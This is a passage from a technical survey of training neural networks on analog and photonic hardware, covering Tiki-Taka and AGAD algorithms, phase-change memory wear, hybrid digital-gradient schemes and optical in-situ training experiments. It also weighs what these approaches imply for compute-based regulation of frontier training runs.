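Perfectly symmetric devices did no better than 1.0% on the convolutional network either, so the small remaining gap came from defects other than asymmetry. A recurrent network that predicts the next character of *War and Peace* was harder to train. Tiki-Taka clearly improved on analog gradient descent but fell short of symmetric devices until the simulation cut the noise in reading $A$ by a factor of ten. Even symmetric devices did not match floating point on this network, which the paper attributes to their limited number of states.

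The algorithm adds modest overhead. It needs two arrays for each matrix, though these could be stacked. Transferring after every example raises the number of operations per example from three to five, while transferring after every five examples slows training by about 15%.

In 2024, after Tiki-Taka had gone five years without a proof, Wu and colleagues proved that it eliminates the permanent error and that training converges about as fast as digital gradient descent, apart from a constant factor. A single update at the optimum shows the main idea. Analog gradient descent shifts the expected weight by an amount proportional to its learning rate $\alpha$. In Tiki-Taka, the noise first passes through $A$, which has its own learning rate $\beta$, so the shift is proportional to $\alpha\beta$. If $\beta$ is 0.01, the shift is a hundred times smaller.

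The theorem assumes the device formula above, with the symmetric point exactly at zero. It also assumes that the gradients are noisy enough, because the noise returns $A$ to zero. In the accompanying simulations on handwritten digits, Tiki-Taka came within 1% of digital accuracy, while analog gradient descent lost more than 6% on a convolutional network. In the same paper, Tiki-Taka roughly matched or beat digital training on three larger image classifiers from the ResNet family. This is weak evidence about large networks, because only the last layer of each classifier was analog.

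Real devices don't follow such a simple formula. In 2025, Wu and colleagues extended the theory to almost any smooth response in which steps shrink to zero at the ends of the range. If upward steps are stronger than downward ones by a factor of $(1+c)/(1-c)$ at zero, the symmetric point moves to $ct$. Raising $c$ from 0.1 to 0.3 made Tiki-Taka worse than the plain gradient descent it was meant to replace. They proved that shifting the symmetric point back to zero restores exact convergence, but only for losses with a single bowl-shaped minimum, which neural networks don't have. They expect the proof to extend to neural networks but leave this for later work.

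Its simulations fine-tuned three ResNet models on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, sets of small images in 10 and 100 classes. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model and task | Digital | Analog gradient descent | Tiki-Taka |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 10 classes | 95.4 | 84.5 | 94.8 |
| ResNet-50, 10 classes | 96.6 | 94.4 | 96.3 |
| ResNet-18, 100 classes | 81.1 | 69.0 | 76.2 |
| ResNet-50, 100 classes | 84.0 | 79.9 | 80.8 |

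Tiki-Taka nearly matched digital training on the easier task, but with 100 classes it still trailed by 3 to 5 percentage points. An algorithm that converges exactly in theory may therefore still fall short of digital accuracy in practice. The convergence analysis assumes arbitrarily small pulses, but real pulses have a finite size.

Coarse steps need a separate remedy. It was Tiki-Taka that failed to converge in Li and colleagues' test with 4-bit devices. They propose splitting each weight over several arrays,

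$$\overline{W} = W^{(0)} + \gamma W^{(1)} + \gamma^2 W^{(2)} + \dots,$$

with $\gamma$ below 1, so that each further array makes finer corrections. Two arrays of 16-state devices can represent up to 256 values and three up to 4,096. The coarser arrays stay fixed while the next one learns what they got wrong. In theory the remaining error shrinks exponentially with the number of arrays, and in simulated image classification the method did better than earlier analog ones. It costs extra arrays, but resistive memory with few states is much easier to manufacture than memory with thousands.

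### Phase-change memory and paired devices

Tiki-Taka needs devices whose conductance can change gradually in both directions, but phase-change cells allow only gradual increases. Short heating pulses crystallise the material a little at a time, which raises the conductance in small steps. To lower the conductance, the chip has to melt the material, which causes an abrupt drop.

The usual workaround uses the pair of cells, $G^+$ and $G^-$, whose difference represents the weight. The chip pulses $G^+$ to raise the weight and $G^-$ to lower it, and each pulse only increases a cell's value. A weight that receives 1,000 increases and 1,000 decreases ends up where it began, but each cell has taken 1,000 steps upwards, and a cell with a range of 600 steps would have reached its maximum long before. The chip then has to read the pair, reset both cells and write the difference back. It does this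 cell by cell, so the update no longer takes constant time. Gokmen and Haensch say that their algorithm cannot remove this problem. The two cells also have to match closely, and their steps have to be nearly linear.

Training directly on such cells works poorly. *Mixed-Precision Deep Learning Based on Computational Memory* (2020) cites a simulation in which writing each update straight into phase-change memory gave a network at most 83% accuracy on handwritten digits. The same kind of network reached 97.73% when a digital memory collected the updates first.

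Ambrogio and colleagues proposed an analog remedy in *Equivalent-accuracy accelerated neural-network training using analogue memory* (2018), which adds a capacitor, controlled by three transistors, to the phase-change cells of each weight. The capacitor takes the frequent small updates, because transistors can add or remove charge in nearly equal steps. Before the charge leaks away, the chip transfers the accumulated change to the phase-change cells, which keep it. The paper reported the same accuracy as software training on small image datasets. Li and colleagues object that the design is slow and takes up a lot of area, since each transfer involves pulsing, reading and correcting a cell.

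Other researchers have looked for a better material. *In situ Parallel Training of Analog Neural Network Using Electrochemical Random-Access Memory* (2021) uses electrochemical cells because most analog memories respond nonlinearly and unpredictably and vary too much between devices. These cells offer finer control, but they have the manufacturing problems that Li and colleagues describe.

### Wear

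Algorithms can compensate for asymmetric updates and, with enough arrays, for coarse steps. They cannot change how many writes a cell can take before it fails, but they can control which cells are written.

Training a model on 15 trillion tokens in batches of 15 million requires $10^6$ writes per cell if the chip updates each weight once per batch, and $1.5 \times 10^{13}$ if it writes after every token, as the pulse scheme does. The table compares both counts with the endurance figures given earlier for resistive and phase-change memory and with a typical rating for flash.

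| Memory | Writes survived | One write per batch | One write per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash | $10^4$–$10^5$ | 10–100 times too many | At least 150 million times too many |
| Phase-change and ordinary resistive | $10^6$–$10^8$ | 1–100% of its life | 150,000 to 15 million times too many |
| Best resistive | $10^{12}$ | Negligible | 15 times too many |
| SRAM and capacitors | No practical limit | Negligible | Negligible |

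At the projected 180 nanoseconds per token, a cell that survives $10^8$ writes would last 18 seconds, and one that survives $10^{12}$ would last about two days.

This overstates the problem in two ways. Endurance figures usually count full switches between the lowest and highest state, and Gokmen and Vlasov argue that training needs endurance only for small steps. Most tokens also produce no coincidence at a given cell. In their digit network, average activity was about 20% in the forward pass and under 1% in the backward pass. If forward and backward activity are independent, 10 pulse slots give at most one coincidence per 50 examples, or $3 \times 10^{11}$ pulses over 15 trillion tokens. If 600 small pulses wear a cell as much as one full switch, this equals $5 \times 10^8$ switches. The best resistive cells would easily survive that many, but ordinary ones would still fail. Both corrections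 are guesses for a large language model, whose errors may be distributed quite differently. The assumption about wear from small pulses also needs measurements on each material.

One write per batch seems to be within the endurance of every memory type except flash, but the batch's gradients then have to accumulate somewhere else. Tiki-Taka accumulates them in $A$, which still takes a write for every token. $C$ changes less often. In a matrix with 8,192 columns and a transfer after every token, each column of $C$ changes once per 8,192 tokens, or 1.8 billion times in the whole run. Ordinary resistive cells don't survive that many writes, so the transfers would have to be less frequent.

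A capacitor does not wear out, but its charge leaks. If it lost charge as fast as the silicon gain cells proposed for attention, which keep their signal for about 5 milliseconds, the chip would have to transfer the result at least every 28,000 tokens. The phase-change cells would then receive about 540 million writes, which is again too many. Oxide transistors, which hold charge a thousand times longer, would reduce this to about 540,000 writes, which even the least durable phase-change cells in the table could survive. However, this design needs a capacitor and several transistors for every weight, so it loses much of the density that made the crossbar attractive.

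## Training with analog arithmetic and digital master weights

Uneven pulses and wear do the most damage when every outer product is written to the array. A hybrid machine avoids much of this by computing the weight gradients digitally and writing to the array only occasionally. The array still computes the forward and backward products, which analog hardware does well, but a digital processor has to compute a gradient for every weight.

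### Writing only whole steps

For each weight, the processor keeps a running total $\chi$ of the changes that the array has not yet received. After each update $\Delta W$, it computes

$$\chi \leftarrow \chi + \Delta W, \qquad p = \text{trunc}\!\left(\frac{\chi}{\varepsilon}\right), \qquad \chi \leftarrow \chi - p\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the average change from one pulse and trunc drops the fraction. The cell then gets $p$ pulses, upward or downward depending on the sign. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.096 and every update is 0.001. The cell gets its first pulse at the 96th update. After 1,000 updates it has had 10 pulses, worth 0.96, and the remaining 0.04 is still in digital memory.

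$\chi$ is only a remainder, whereas master weights in digital training are a full copy, but both need one precise number per weight. With just a remainder stored digitally, the weights exist only in the array. The processor has no record of their exact values, because the chip sends pulses without reading the cell afterwards. If a pulse moves a cell too far, the next forward pass uses the wrong weight, and later gradients tend to push it back. Moderate write errors therefore act as extra noise in training.

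### The phase-change experiment

*Mixed-Precision Deep Learning Based on Computational Memory* tested the scheme on a network for handwritten digits with 784 inputs, 250 hidden units and 10 outputs. Each of its 198,760 weights was stored in two phase-change cells. Training made 30 passes through 60,000 images, one image at a time. A pulse changed a weight by 0.096 on a range from −1 to 1, which gives only about 20 steps, compared with the 600 states often quoted for updates inside the array. The network reached the 97.73% accuracy cited earlier, while the same network trained in 64-bit software reached 98.30%.

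The software version updated every weight after every image, or 1.8 million times each over the run. The hybrid made over a thousand times fewer updates, averaging fewer than 1,800 per weight. Phase-change cells survive at least a million writes, so wear would not have been a problem. Every 100 images, the system checked for pairs in which one cell had passed the top of its range while the difference between the two was still less than three quarters of that range. In each such pair, it reset both cells and wrote the difference back.

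Another run used one cell per weight, with highly asymmetric updates. An upward pulse changed the conductance by 0.77 microsiemens and a downward pulse by about 8, roughly the cell's whole range. The processor used a different $\varepsilon$ for each direction, and accuracy was still 97.47%.

The experiment tested weight storage and writing more than analog multiplication, because the equipment could access only one cell at a time and software had to read the conductances and compute both products. A separate validation in which the read voltage varied with the inputs and errors gave nearly identical results.

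In simulation, the scheme also trained an image classifier with 1.5 million parameters to 86.46% accuracy, slightly above the 86.24% reached in 32-bit software. The choice of optimizer mattered in a simulation of an image generator, which trained successfully only with batches of 100 and momentum, even in 32-bit software. A digital processor can handle both, while the basic pulse scheme applies one outer product at a time and supports neither.

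The paper also estimates that a purpose-built chip for the digit network would use 83 nanojoules per training image, compared with 1,870 for a digital chip with 4-bit weights. The weight update would use 62 of the 83 nanojoules, even though the design rounds inputs and errors to 3 bits, which leaves only about 1% of the gradient entries nonzero and greatly reduces the update's energy. The digital gradient accounts for most of the energy because analog hardware computes the other two matrix products in each training step with much less.

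### Why the gradient is hard to move into the array

In *Making Analog Training Scale*, Wu, Gokmen and colleagues (2026) extended the scheme to transformers with 6.8 million to 123.6 million parameters. They simulated training from scratch on arrays of lithium-based electrochemical cells, using a device model fitted to measurements.

Their main argument for a digital gradient is that most contributions to it cancel. If $g_b$ is the contribution of example $b$ to one weight's gradient, they measure cancellation by

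$$\kappa = \frac{\sum_b |g_b|}{\left|\sum_b g_b\right|}.$$

Gradient contributions of +10.0 and −9.9 sum to 0.1, so $\kappa$ is 199. FP8 numbers between 8 and 16 are 1 apart, so 9.9 rounds to 10 and the gradient becomes zero. In the measured transformer, the average $\kappa$ was well above 1 in all six types of weight matrix. An array that adds these contributions as pulses has the same problem, plus noise.

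In a small digital test by Wu and colleagues, rounding the weights or the activations to FP8 did almost no harm, but rounding the gradient path to FP8 ruined training. NVIDIA has nevertheless trained successfully with 4-bit gradients, probably because it rounds only the numbers being multiplied and keeps the accumulated weight gradients in FP32, whereas Wu and colleagues rounded the weight gradients too.

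The 2020 version of the scheme, which used plain gradient descent and fixed converter ranges, failed on these transformers. Its loss stayed near 10.8, about what uniform guessing among 50,000 tokens would give, and switching to Adam barely helped. Training worked once the processor rescaled each input vector to fit the converters and set the starting weights to use a fixed share of the conductance range, regardless of layer width.

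Analog training still gave a higher loss than digital training, by 4%, 6% and 7% at the three model sizes in the step-by-step comparison. The gap between NVIDIA's FP4 and FP8 models was about 1.5%. In the fitted curves, loss falls with parameter count $N$ as $N^{-0.231}$ for analog training and $N^{-0.238}$ for digital, so the relative gap would widen slowly as models grow. By the analog curve, closing a 7% gap takes about 34% more parameters, or about 80% more compute if the training text grows in proportion.

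That penalty is tolerable if the hardware saves enough energy, but the simulation doesn't show that it would, because it left out the energy, area and delay of the 16-bit DACs and 9-bit ADCs it assumed. The main results also come from one run per size, so the small difference between the two curves could be due to chance.

### What stays digital

The analog array computes two of the three products in a training step, $Wx$ and $W^{\top}\delta$. Digital hardware computes the third, $\delta x^{\top}$, which accounts for $2N$ of the $6N$ FLOP per token. A run of $10^{25}$ FLOP therefore still needs about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ digital FLOP. If each GPU sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP per second, 1,000 GPUs could do this digital work in 96 days. A fully digital run would need 3,000 GPUs to finish in the same time.

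The digital side also has to store FP32 master weights and Adam's averages, which take 12 bytes per parameter, or 12 terabytes for $10^{12}$ parameters. A mixture-of-experts design would reduce the arithmetic but not this memory. Storing the optimizer state in fewer bits would reduce the memory.

The digital side does at least a third of the arithmetic, because attention, normalisation and the nonlinear functions normally stay digital too. In the earlier example of a transformer with a width of 8,192, attention adds only about 1% to the arithmetic at contexts of 1,024 tokens. If the whole run used contexts of 131,072 tokens, attention would add about $8N$ per token, and the digital side would do $10N$ of the $14N$ total, or 71%.

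A hybrid that worked at this scale would weaken the second premise of the argument for compute rules, which is that the new hardware cannot train frontier models. The hybrid would still need a digital cluster about a third as large as before, with terabytes of memory, so governments would have a large machine to find. But an overseer who counted only digital operations would underestimate the run's total compute by a factor of three.

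### A physical forward pass and a digital backward pass

Physics-aware training leaves more of the work to digital hardware. Wright, Onodera and colleagues (2022), in *Deep physical neural networks trained with backpropagation*, developed it for systems that don't multiply matrices at all, such as a vibrating metal plate. Any physical process that turns inputs $x$ and adjustable settings $\theta$ into outputs can serve as a layer. The difficulty is that backpropagation needs the slope of the layer's response, and the device doesn't provide it. The method works as follows:

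1. The physical system receives $x$ and $\theta$ and produces an output $y$.
2. A computer compares $y$ with the desired output and computes the error.
3. A digital model $f_{\text{model}}$ of the system supplies the slopes, which give the estimated gradient

$$g = \left(\frac{\partial f_{\text{model}}}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial L}{\partial y}.$$

4. The computer changes $\theta$ against this gradient and repeats the process with another example.

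The error is measured on the real device, so training adapts the settings to the device's defects, including those the model leaves out. The slopes only need to be roughly right, because a small enough step lowers the loss whenever its direction is less than 90 degrees from the true downhill direction.

In one experiment, a system that passed laser pulses through a frequency-mixing crystal learned to classify spoken vowels with 93% accuracy. When the team trained the settings entirely in the digital model and then transferred them, accuracy peaked at about 40%, even though the model was very accurate and included noise. Small errors probably accumulated from layer to layer.

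Three systems also learned to recognise handwritten digits through physics-aware training. The metal plate reached 87% accuracy and a transistor circuit reached 93%. A combination of digital layers and the laser system reached 97%, compared with about 90% for the digital layers alone.

If the physical layers were ordinary weight matrices, the digital side would compute both $W^{\top}\delta$ and $\delta x^{\top}$, which take $4N$ of the $6N$ operations per token, or $6.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP in a run of $10^{25}$. For a more complicated system, the computer usually has to run the digital model forwards before it can calculate gradients, so the physical forward pass may save no digital work. Wright and colleagues therefore expect significant benefits only at inference. They suggest that a second physical network could learn to estimate the updates, so that later training would need no digital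 help, but they did not build one.

### Keeping the gradient in the array

Later versions of Tiki-Taka avoid the digital outer product, which reduces the digital share much further. Like the original, they collect gradients in an auxiliary array $A$ and pass them slowly to the array that holds the weights.

Tiki-Taka version 2 adds a digital matrix $H$ between the two arrays. After every few examples, the chip reads one row of $A$, subtracts the reference values stored in another array, and adds the result to the same row of $H$. When an entry in $H$ passes a threshold, the chip sends one pulse to the corresponding weight and resets the entry. $H$ resembles the running total $\chi$, but it receives gradients that $A$ has already added up, so the processor handles one row at a time instead of the whole matrix. Averaging in $H$ also removes much of the noise. *Fast offset corrected in-memory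 training* (Rasch, Carta and colleagues, 2023) reports that 15 states per device were enough to train a recurrent network to acceptable accuracy with this algorithm.

The algorithm's weakness is its reference values. If a stored reference is wrong by an offset $o$, every reading of a gradient $g$ comes out as $g + o$, and the error keeps accumulating in $H$. The "chopped" variant borrows a remedy from amplifier design. It repeatedly flips the sign of the inputs before they reach $A$ and flips the readings back afterwards. The gradient changes sign twice and the offset only once, so two equal periods give

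$$(g + o) + (g - o) = 2g.$$

With $g = 0.1$ and $o = 0.3$, the two readings are 0.4 and −0.2, which sum to 0.2. Beyond the limit of about 25% mentioned earlier, the offset can push $H$ over its threshold before the next flip cancels it. Only a lower learning rate fixes this.

AGAD (analog gradient accumulation with dynamic reference) drops the stored reference. Instead, at each flip, it saves a running average of recent readings of $A$ in digital memory and measures later readings against that average. This removes constant offsets of any size. AGAD also works on nearly symmetric devices, such as capacitors, where the other two variants do poorly because they rely on asymmetry to pull $A$ back to zero.

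Rasch and colleagues give formulas for the resources each method needs. The table applies them to a matrix of 512 by 512 weights, with 8-bit digital numbers and one row of $A$ read after every two examples.

| Method | Digital memory | Digital operations per example | Time for the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent in the array | 1 kB | 1,024 | 31 ns |
| Tiki-Taka version 2, plain or chopped | 263 kB | 1,536 | 56 ns |
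| AGAD | 787 kB | 2,560 | 62 ns |
| Digital gradient (batches of 100) | 365 kB | 524,800 | 3,025 ns |

The times assume that each array has 175 billion digital operations per second to itself. The forward and backward products take about 40 nanoseconds each, so an array with a digital gradient would sit idle more than 95% of the time. In their tutorial on IBM's simulation software, Le Gallo and colleagues call this the main drawback of the hybrid scheme, because its digital work grows with the square of the matrix width. A faster digital processor would reduce the idle time, but would also make digital hardware a larger part of the machine's computing capacity.

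All three products for this matrix take about 1.57 million operations per example. Tiki-Taka version 2 does about 0.1% of them digitally, and AGAD does about 0.16%. In a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP, those shares come to $1.0 \times 10^{22}$ and $1.6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. Attention at short contexts would add about $10^{23}$ FLOP, making it the largest digital task. Under the same assumption as before, about 30 GPUs could do all of this digital work in 96 days. A model with $10^{12}$ parameters would need 1 to 3 terabytes of digital memory.

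If AGAD worked at frontier scale, regulators could no longer count on a hybrid system to include a large digital cluster. The digital part would be small enough to escape rules written for large clusters, although the analog part would still be an enormous machine.

There is less evidence for AGAD at scale than for the hybrid with a digital gradient. Rasch and colleagues simulated three networks with 77,000 to 235,000 parameters and briefly tested an image transformer with 4.3 million. IBM Research's *New algorithms open possibilities for training AI models on analog chips* reports that larger networks still perform worse than they should, and quotes Tayfun Gokmen, who leads the work, as saying the team doesn't understand why. Cancellation in the gradient may be part of the reason. Tiki-Taka's slow averaging also resembles momentum but lacks Adam's separate step size for each weight.

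Wear is another obstacle. In a simulated digit classifier, the most frequently pulsed cells in $A$ received 0.5 to 4 pulses per example, and the most frequently pulsed weight cells received 0.0002 to 0.0004. If those rates held for each of 15 trillion tokens, $A$ would need to withstand at least 7.5 trillion pulses and the weight cells 3 to 6 billion. Both counts are too high for ordinary resistive memory. With AGAD, $A$ could use capacitors instead, because it has to hold its contents for only about 100 to 1,000 examples. The weight cells would still need unusually durable memory or less frequent writes.

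In *Implementation of offset corrected AGAD algorithm on 130-nm CMOS technology–based RRAM array*, Lee, Solomon and colleagues (2026) report the first use of AGAD on a physical array. Each cell has four transistors to keep pulses from disturbing its neighbours, which makes it about four times as large as a cell with one. They used the array to move a set of weights to their target values, a much easier task than training a network, and reached a final loss of 0.005.

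## The largest networks trained in place on analog and photonic hardware

Published results for *in-situ training*, in which the physical device takes part in the learning loop, range from a few dozen parameters to more than a billion. Parameter counts alone are misleading. In the billion-parameter case, a GPU did about 99.9% of the arithmetic, while in the smallest case a photonic chip did nearly all of the matrix work. A result's significance depends on whether the network started untrained or with digitally trained weights, how much of each training step ran in the device, and whether the device was real or simulated.

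### Backpropagation with light

A mesh of interferometers multiplies a vector by a matrix when light crosses it from left to right. Light crossing from right to left is multiplied by the transpose of that matrix, because each path transmits equally well in both directions, a property called reciprocity. The chip can compute both $Wx$ and $W^{\top}\delta$ with the same settings. The gradients are harder to get, because training adjusts the phase shifters inside the mesh, and each phase shifter's gradient depends on the light at its location.

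*Training of photonic neural networks through in situ backpropagation* (2018) proposed measuring these gradients by interference, and Pai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Experimentally realized in situ backpropagation for deep learning in nanophotonic neural networks*, carried out the proposal on a silicon chip. Let $a$ be the amplitude of the forward light at a phase shifter with setting $\eta$, and $b$ the amplitude of the backward light, which carries the error. Both are complex numbers, which record the strength and the phase of the light. The gradient is

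$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \eta} = -\operatorname{Im}(ab).$$

A detector measures only power, so it cannot read this product directly. The method obtains it from three passes:

1. The input goes forwards through the mesh, and a detector at the phase shifter records $|a|^2$.
2. The error goes backwards, and the detector records $|b|^2$. Circuits on the input side measure the strength and phase of the light that comes out.
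3. The chip reverses the phase of that light, shifts it by a quarter of a cycle, adds it to the original input and sends the sum forwards. In a mesh without losses, the reversed light retraces the path of the error, so the detector records $|a - ib^{*}|^2$, where $b^{*}$ is $b$ with its phase reversed.

The last power equals $|a|^2 + |b|^2 - 2\operatorname{Im}(ab)$, so subtracting the first two powers from it and halving the result gives the gradient. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5i$, the three powers are 1, 0.25 and 0.25, and the gradient is $(0.25 - 1 - 0.25)/2 = -0.5$.

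Each training example needs three passes through the mesh, however many phase shifters it has, because the light interferes at all of them at once. But every phase shifter needs its own detector, so a mesh with $N$ inputs requires about $N^2$ readings, compared with $N$ for inference. Pai and colleagues propose a small feedback circuit at each phase shifter that would apply the update without converting anything to digital form. They tested the measurement this circuit relies on, but their chip did not contain the circuit.

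The experiment was tiny. The chip multiplied by a 4 by 4 matrix, using six interferometers with two phase settings each. The team reprogrammed the chip between layers to imitate a three-layer network with about 36 settings, while a computer calculated the nonlinear functions and ran the optimizer. The network learned to classify points in a plane from 200 training examples. When the task was to tell whether points were inside or outside a circle, it classified 96% of the test points correctly, with the learned settings running in a computer model of the chip.

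Measurement errors reduced accuracy on a second task, which had crescent-shaped regions. Accuracy on the training points was 87%, and it rose to 95% when the team replaced the measured phases of the light with the correct values from a simulation. In a separate test, the analog gradient measurement became less accurate as the settings approached their best values, where training needs small, precise corrections. Pai and colleagues studied handwritten digits only in simulation.

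Training took up to 31 hours, mostly because a motorised stage had to move an infrared camera across the chip and settle about 15,000 times. Detectors built into the chip would remove that delay, so the training time is a poor measure of the method's speed. This is still the most complete case of in-place training described here by the standards above, because a real chip performed the forward products, the backward products and the interference that yields the gradient.

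Other optical methods change one part of this procedure. *Training neural networks with end-to-end optical backpropagation* (2023) aims to perform the nonlinear steps optically as well. Fully forward mode training uses a symmetry of the optical system to send the error in the same direction as the data rather than backward. *Symmetry-driven in-situ physical adjoint computing beyond reciprocity* (2026) also relies on symmetry, for devices that transmit light differently in each direction. *A scalable and programmable optical neural network in a time-synthetic dimension* (2025) infers each weight matrix from light intensities measured in successive layers, then uses the matrix's transpose to calculate the error.

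Another option is to avoid passing errors between layers. *Forward-Forward Training of an Optical Neural Network* (2023) does this with an optical fibre whose behaviour is too complicated to model exactly. The forward-forward algorithm gives each layer its own objective, so it does not need the slope of the fibre's response. Adding the fibre improved the network's performance, but the network had relatively few trainable weights.

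### A convolutional network that exists only in software

*Photonic convolutional neural network with pre-trained in situ training* (Ranjan, Thakral and Sehgal, 2026) describes a photonic image classifier with 1,796 parameters and calls it one of the largest of its kind. It fails all three tests because an NVIDIA A100 GPU trained the network first, the later "in situ" stage was fine-tuning, and no chip existed. According to the paper's data statement, all the results come from software models.

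The digital version reached 97.45% accuracy on handwritten digits after 4.7 hours of training. The same settings scored 84.96% on the simulated chip without hardware defects and 83.54% with them, so the defects account for only 1.42 points of the loss. The other 12.5 points are puzzling, because the paper describes the digital version as numerically identical to the simulated hardware. Fine-tuning with random perturbations then raised accuracy to 94.49%, mostly by recovering this unexplained loss.

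By the paper's count, fine-tuning took about $5 \times 10^{11}$ FLOP and pre-training about $9 \times 10^{12}$, so even if the experiment had used a real chip, the chip would have done only about 5% of the training.

Ranjan and colleagues justify the digital pre-training by arguing that their gradient estimates, with a signal-to-noise ratio of about 0.022, are so noisy that training from random weights would be "effectively a random walk". That ratio doesn't support such a strong conclusion. They computed it at the pre-trained settings, where the true gradient should be small anyway, and used only five images per estimate. Even on a perfect device, the method would have a ratio of roughly $1/\sqrt{1796} \approx 0.024$, because a single random perturbation mixes the effects of all the parameters. Fine-tuning also succeeded from the same starting point when they averaged eight perturbations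 per step.

Ranjan and colleagues took the nonlinear unit in their design from a photonic chip that Bandyopadhyay and colleagues had trained using only forward passes. That chip ran a fully connected network, which Ranjan and colleagues expect to accumulate less noise than their own longer chain of convolution and pooling stages.

### A billion parameters with optical feedback

The largest figure by far is 1.07 billion parameters, for a language transformer that Wang, Müller and colleagues trained using an optical processor in *Streamlined optical training of large-scale modern deep learning architectures* (2024). They call this scale a record for unconventional training hardware. The experiment used real hardware and the network started untrained, so the result depends on what the optics did.

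The algorithm, *direct feedback alignment*, simplifies the backward pass. Backpropagation works out each layer's error from the layer above, one transposed weight matrix at a time. Direct feedback alignment takes the error $e$ at the output and sends it straight to every layer through a fixed random matrix $T^{(l)}$:

$$\delta^{(l)} = \left(T^{(l)} e\right) \odot f'\!\left(z^{(l)}\right),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The weight gradient is still the outer product of $\delta^{(l)}$ and the layer's input. It may seem surprising that random feedback can teach anything, but during training the forward weights gradually change so that the feedback points in a useful direction.

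Light can easily multiply a vector by a random matrix. An array of tiny mirrors imprints the error on a laser beam, the beam scatters through a disordered material that acts as the matrix, and a camera records the resulting pattern. Nobody has to know the matrix entries, as long as they stay nearly constant. Over 20 hours, the output for a given input kept a correlation of about 0.97 with the initial output. At full resolution, the matrix has about a million inputs and two million outputs, or over two trillion entries. That is more than the number of weights in a trillion-parameter model, but no one can set or train the matrix entries.

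In the language experiment, the optical processor computed only this random projection. The GPU did everything else:

- It ran the forward pass through all 40 transformer blocks.
- It trained the output layer and the last block by ordinary backpropagation.
- It fed the optical signal into the end of each other block and backpropagated it inside that block.
- It computed all the weight gradients and applied the updates with Adam.

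About 330 million parameters received the optical signal directly. Most of the others received an error that the GPU had derived from it.

By a rough count, the optical processor did at most about 0.1% of the training operations. The team made two passes through 1.2 million tokens of film dialogue, and each token appeared in 24 overlapping contexts, so the network processed about 58 million token positions. That takes $3.7 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP by the $6ND$ estimate. The optical processor performed about 6 billion operations per second in this task, so it did at most $4.3 \times 10^{14}$ operations over the full 20 hours.

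The optical feedback helped the network learn. When the team trained only the last block and froze the rest, the model did worse. But the optical version learned more slowly than backpropagation, and the gap widened in longer digital runs that imitated the optical method. Optical training also took about 20 hours, compared with 2 for backpropagation. The generated text had the layout of a film script but little logical connection between lines, mainly because the model's context was only 24 tokens. With a context of 1,024 tokens, optical training would have taken more than a month, compared with 100 hours for backpropagation.

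Wang and colleagues also trained networks that suit the hardware better. A vision transformer with 134 million parameters predicted global temperatures about as well as a version trained by backpropagation with the same settings, but took 13 hours to train instead of 53 minutes. A fully connected network with 1.3 billion parameters, 1.03 billion of which received the optical signal directly, did much better than its backpropagation counterpart, but the comparison is weak because the team had chosen the training settings to suit the optical method. A diffusion transformer with 129 million parameters learned to draw digits, with a slightly higher loss than under backpropagation.

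The optical method was faster only in very large fully connected networks. In a network with 96 layers of 3,080 neurons, it took 13.09 milliseconds per example, compared with 13.39 for backpropagation. In a still larger network, it used 19.6 joules per example, compared with 26.1 for backpropagation. The same algorithm used 21.6 joules on a GPU alone, so about 70% of the energy saving came from the algorithm rather than the optical hardware.

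Even with better optics, most of the training computation would stay digital. If direct feedback replaced every backward product in the network, it would remove $2N$ of the $6N$ operations per token, leaving the forward products and weight gradients to digital hardware. An overseer who counted only digital operations would still count two thirds of the run, and would have counted nearly all of the actual experiment.

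### Electronic memory

Among the electronic results, the 2020 phase-change experiment stored and updated the weights in real cells but computed all three products of each training step in software. Lee and colleagues ran the update algorithm on a real resistive array but did not train a network. The larger results for Tiki-Taka and its successors all come from simulation.

The table applies the same tests to the main cases.

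| Case | Parameters | Task and result | Starting weights | What the device did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interferometer mesh | About 36 | Points in a plane, 96% | Untrained | Forward and backward products, interference for the gradient |
| Phase-change cells | 198,760 | Handwritten digits, 97.73% | Untrained | Stored and changed the weights |
| Photonic convolutional network | 1,796 | Handwritten digits, 94.49% | Digitally trained | Nothing, as the chip was simulated |
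| Optical feedback, language | 1.07 billion | Film dialogue, higher loss than backpropagation | Untrained | Random projection of the error |
| Optical feedback, vision transformer | 134 million | Global temperatures, close to backpropagation | Untrained | Random projection of the error |
| Optical feedback, fully connected | 1.3 billion | Global temperatures, less accurate than the vision transformer | Untrained | Random projection of the error |

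None of these devices did all the matrix work of training for a network with even a thousand parameters.

### The distance to a frontier model

Suppose a device could fully train a network with $10^5$ parameters on 100 passes through 60,000 images. The computation would be

$$6 \times 10^5 \times 60{,}000 \times 100 = 3.6 \times 10^{12}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

A GPU that sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP per second would finish this example in 9 milliseconds. A training run of $10^{25}$ FLOP is about 2.8 trillion times as large. The phase-change experiment was close to the example, at $2.1 \times 10^{12}$ FLOP. The optical language experiment was much larger, but $10^{25}$ FLOP is 27 million times its total and 23 billion times its optical part.

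The gap is in both model size and amount of training data. Nemotron 3 Ultra uses 550,000 times as many parameters per token as the example network, and it was trained on 3.3 million times as many tokens as the example network had image presentations. Training on more data requires devices that are faster and survive more updates, but not larger ones. Speed might improve greatly. The photonic chip took nearly two minutes per training iteration because of its moving camera, whereas Gokmen and Vlasov's projected array would take 180 nanoseconds per example.

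Model size is partly a problem for inference too. A trillion-parameter model has about 5 million times as many weights as the network trained in the phase-change experiment, and about 22,000 times as many as the speech model that ran on five analog chips. The model run on such memory was therefore about 230 times as large as the one trained on it. The difference is similar in photonics. Pai and colleagues trained a 4 by 4 circuit and mention commercial inference circuits of up to 64 by 64, which have 256 times as many matrix entries.

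### Barrier or lack of investment

Much of this gap could reflect how little anyone has spent on closing it, since small budgets would likely produce small demonstrations whether or not a deeper obstacle exists. The photonic experiment depended on a camera that moved from spot to spot, and the equipment for the phase-change experiment could reach only one cell at a time. *Roadmap on Neuromorphic Photonics* (Brunner, Shastri and colleagues, 2025), which has contributions from more than 40 research teams, still describes the field as mainly academic. *Physical Foundation Models* puts even the largest programmable crossbar chips below 100 million parameters, so nobody could have trained a large model in place on one chip, however good the method.

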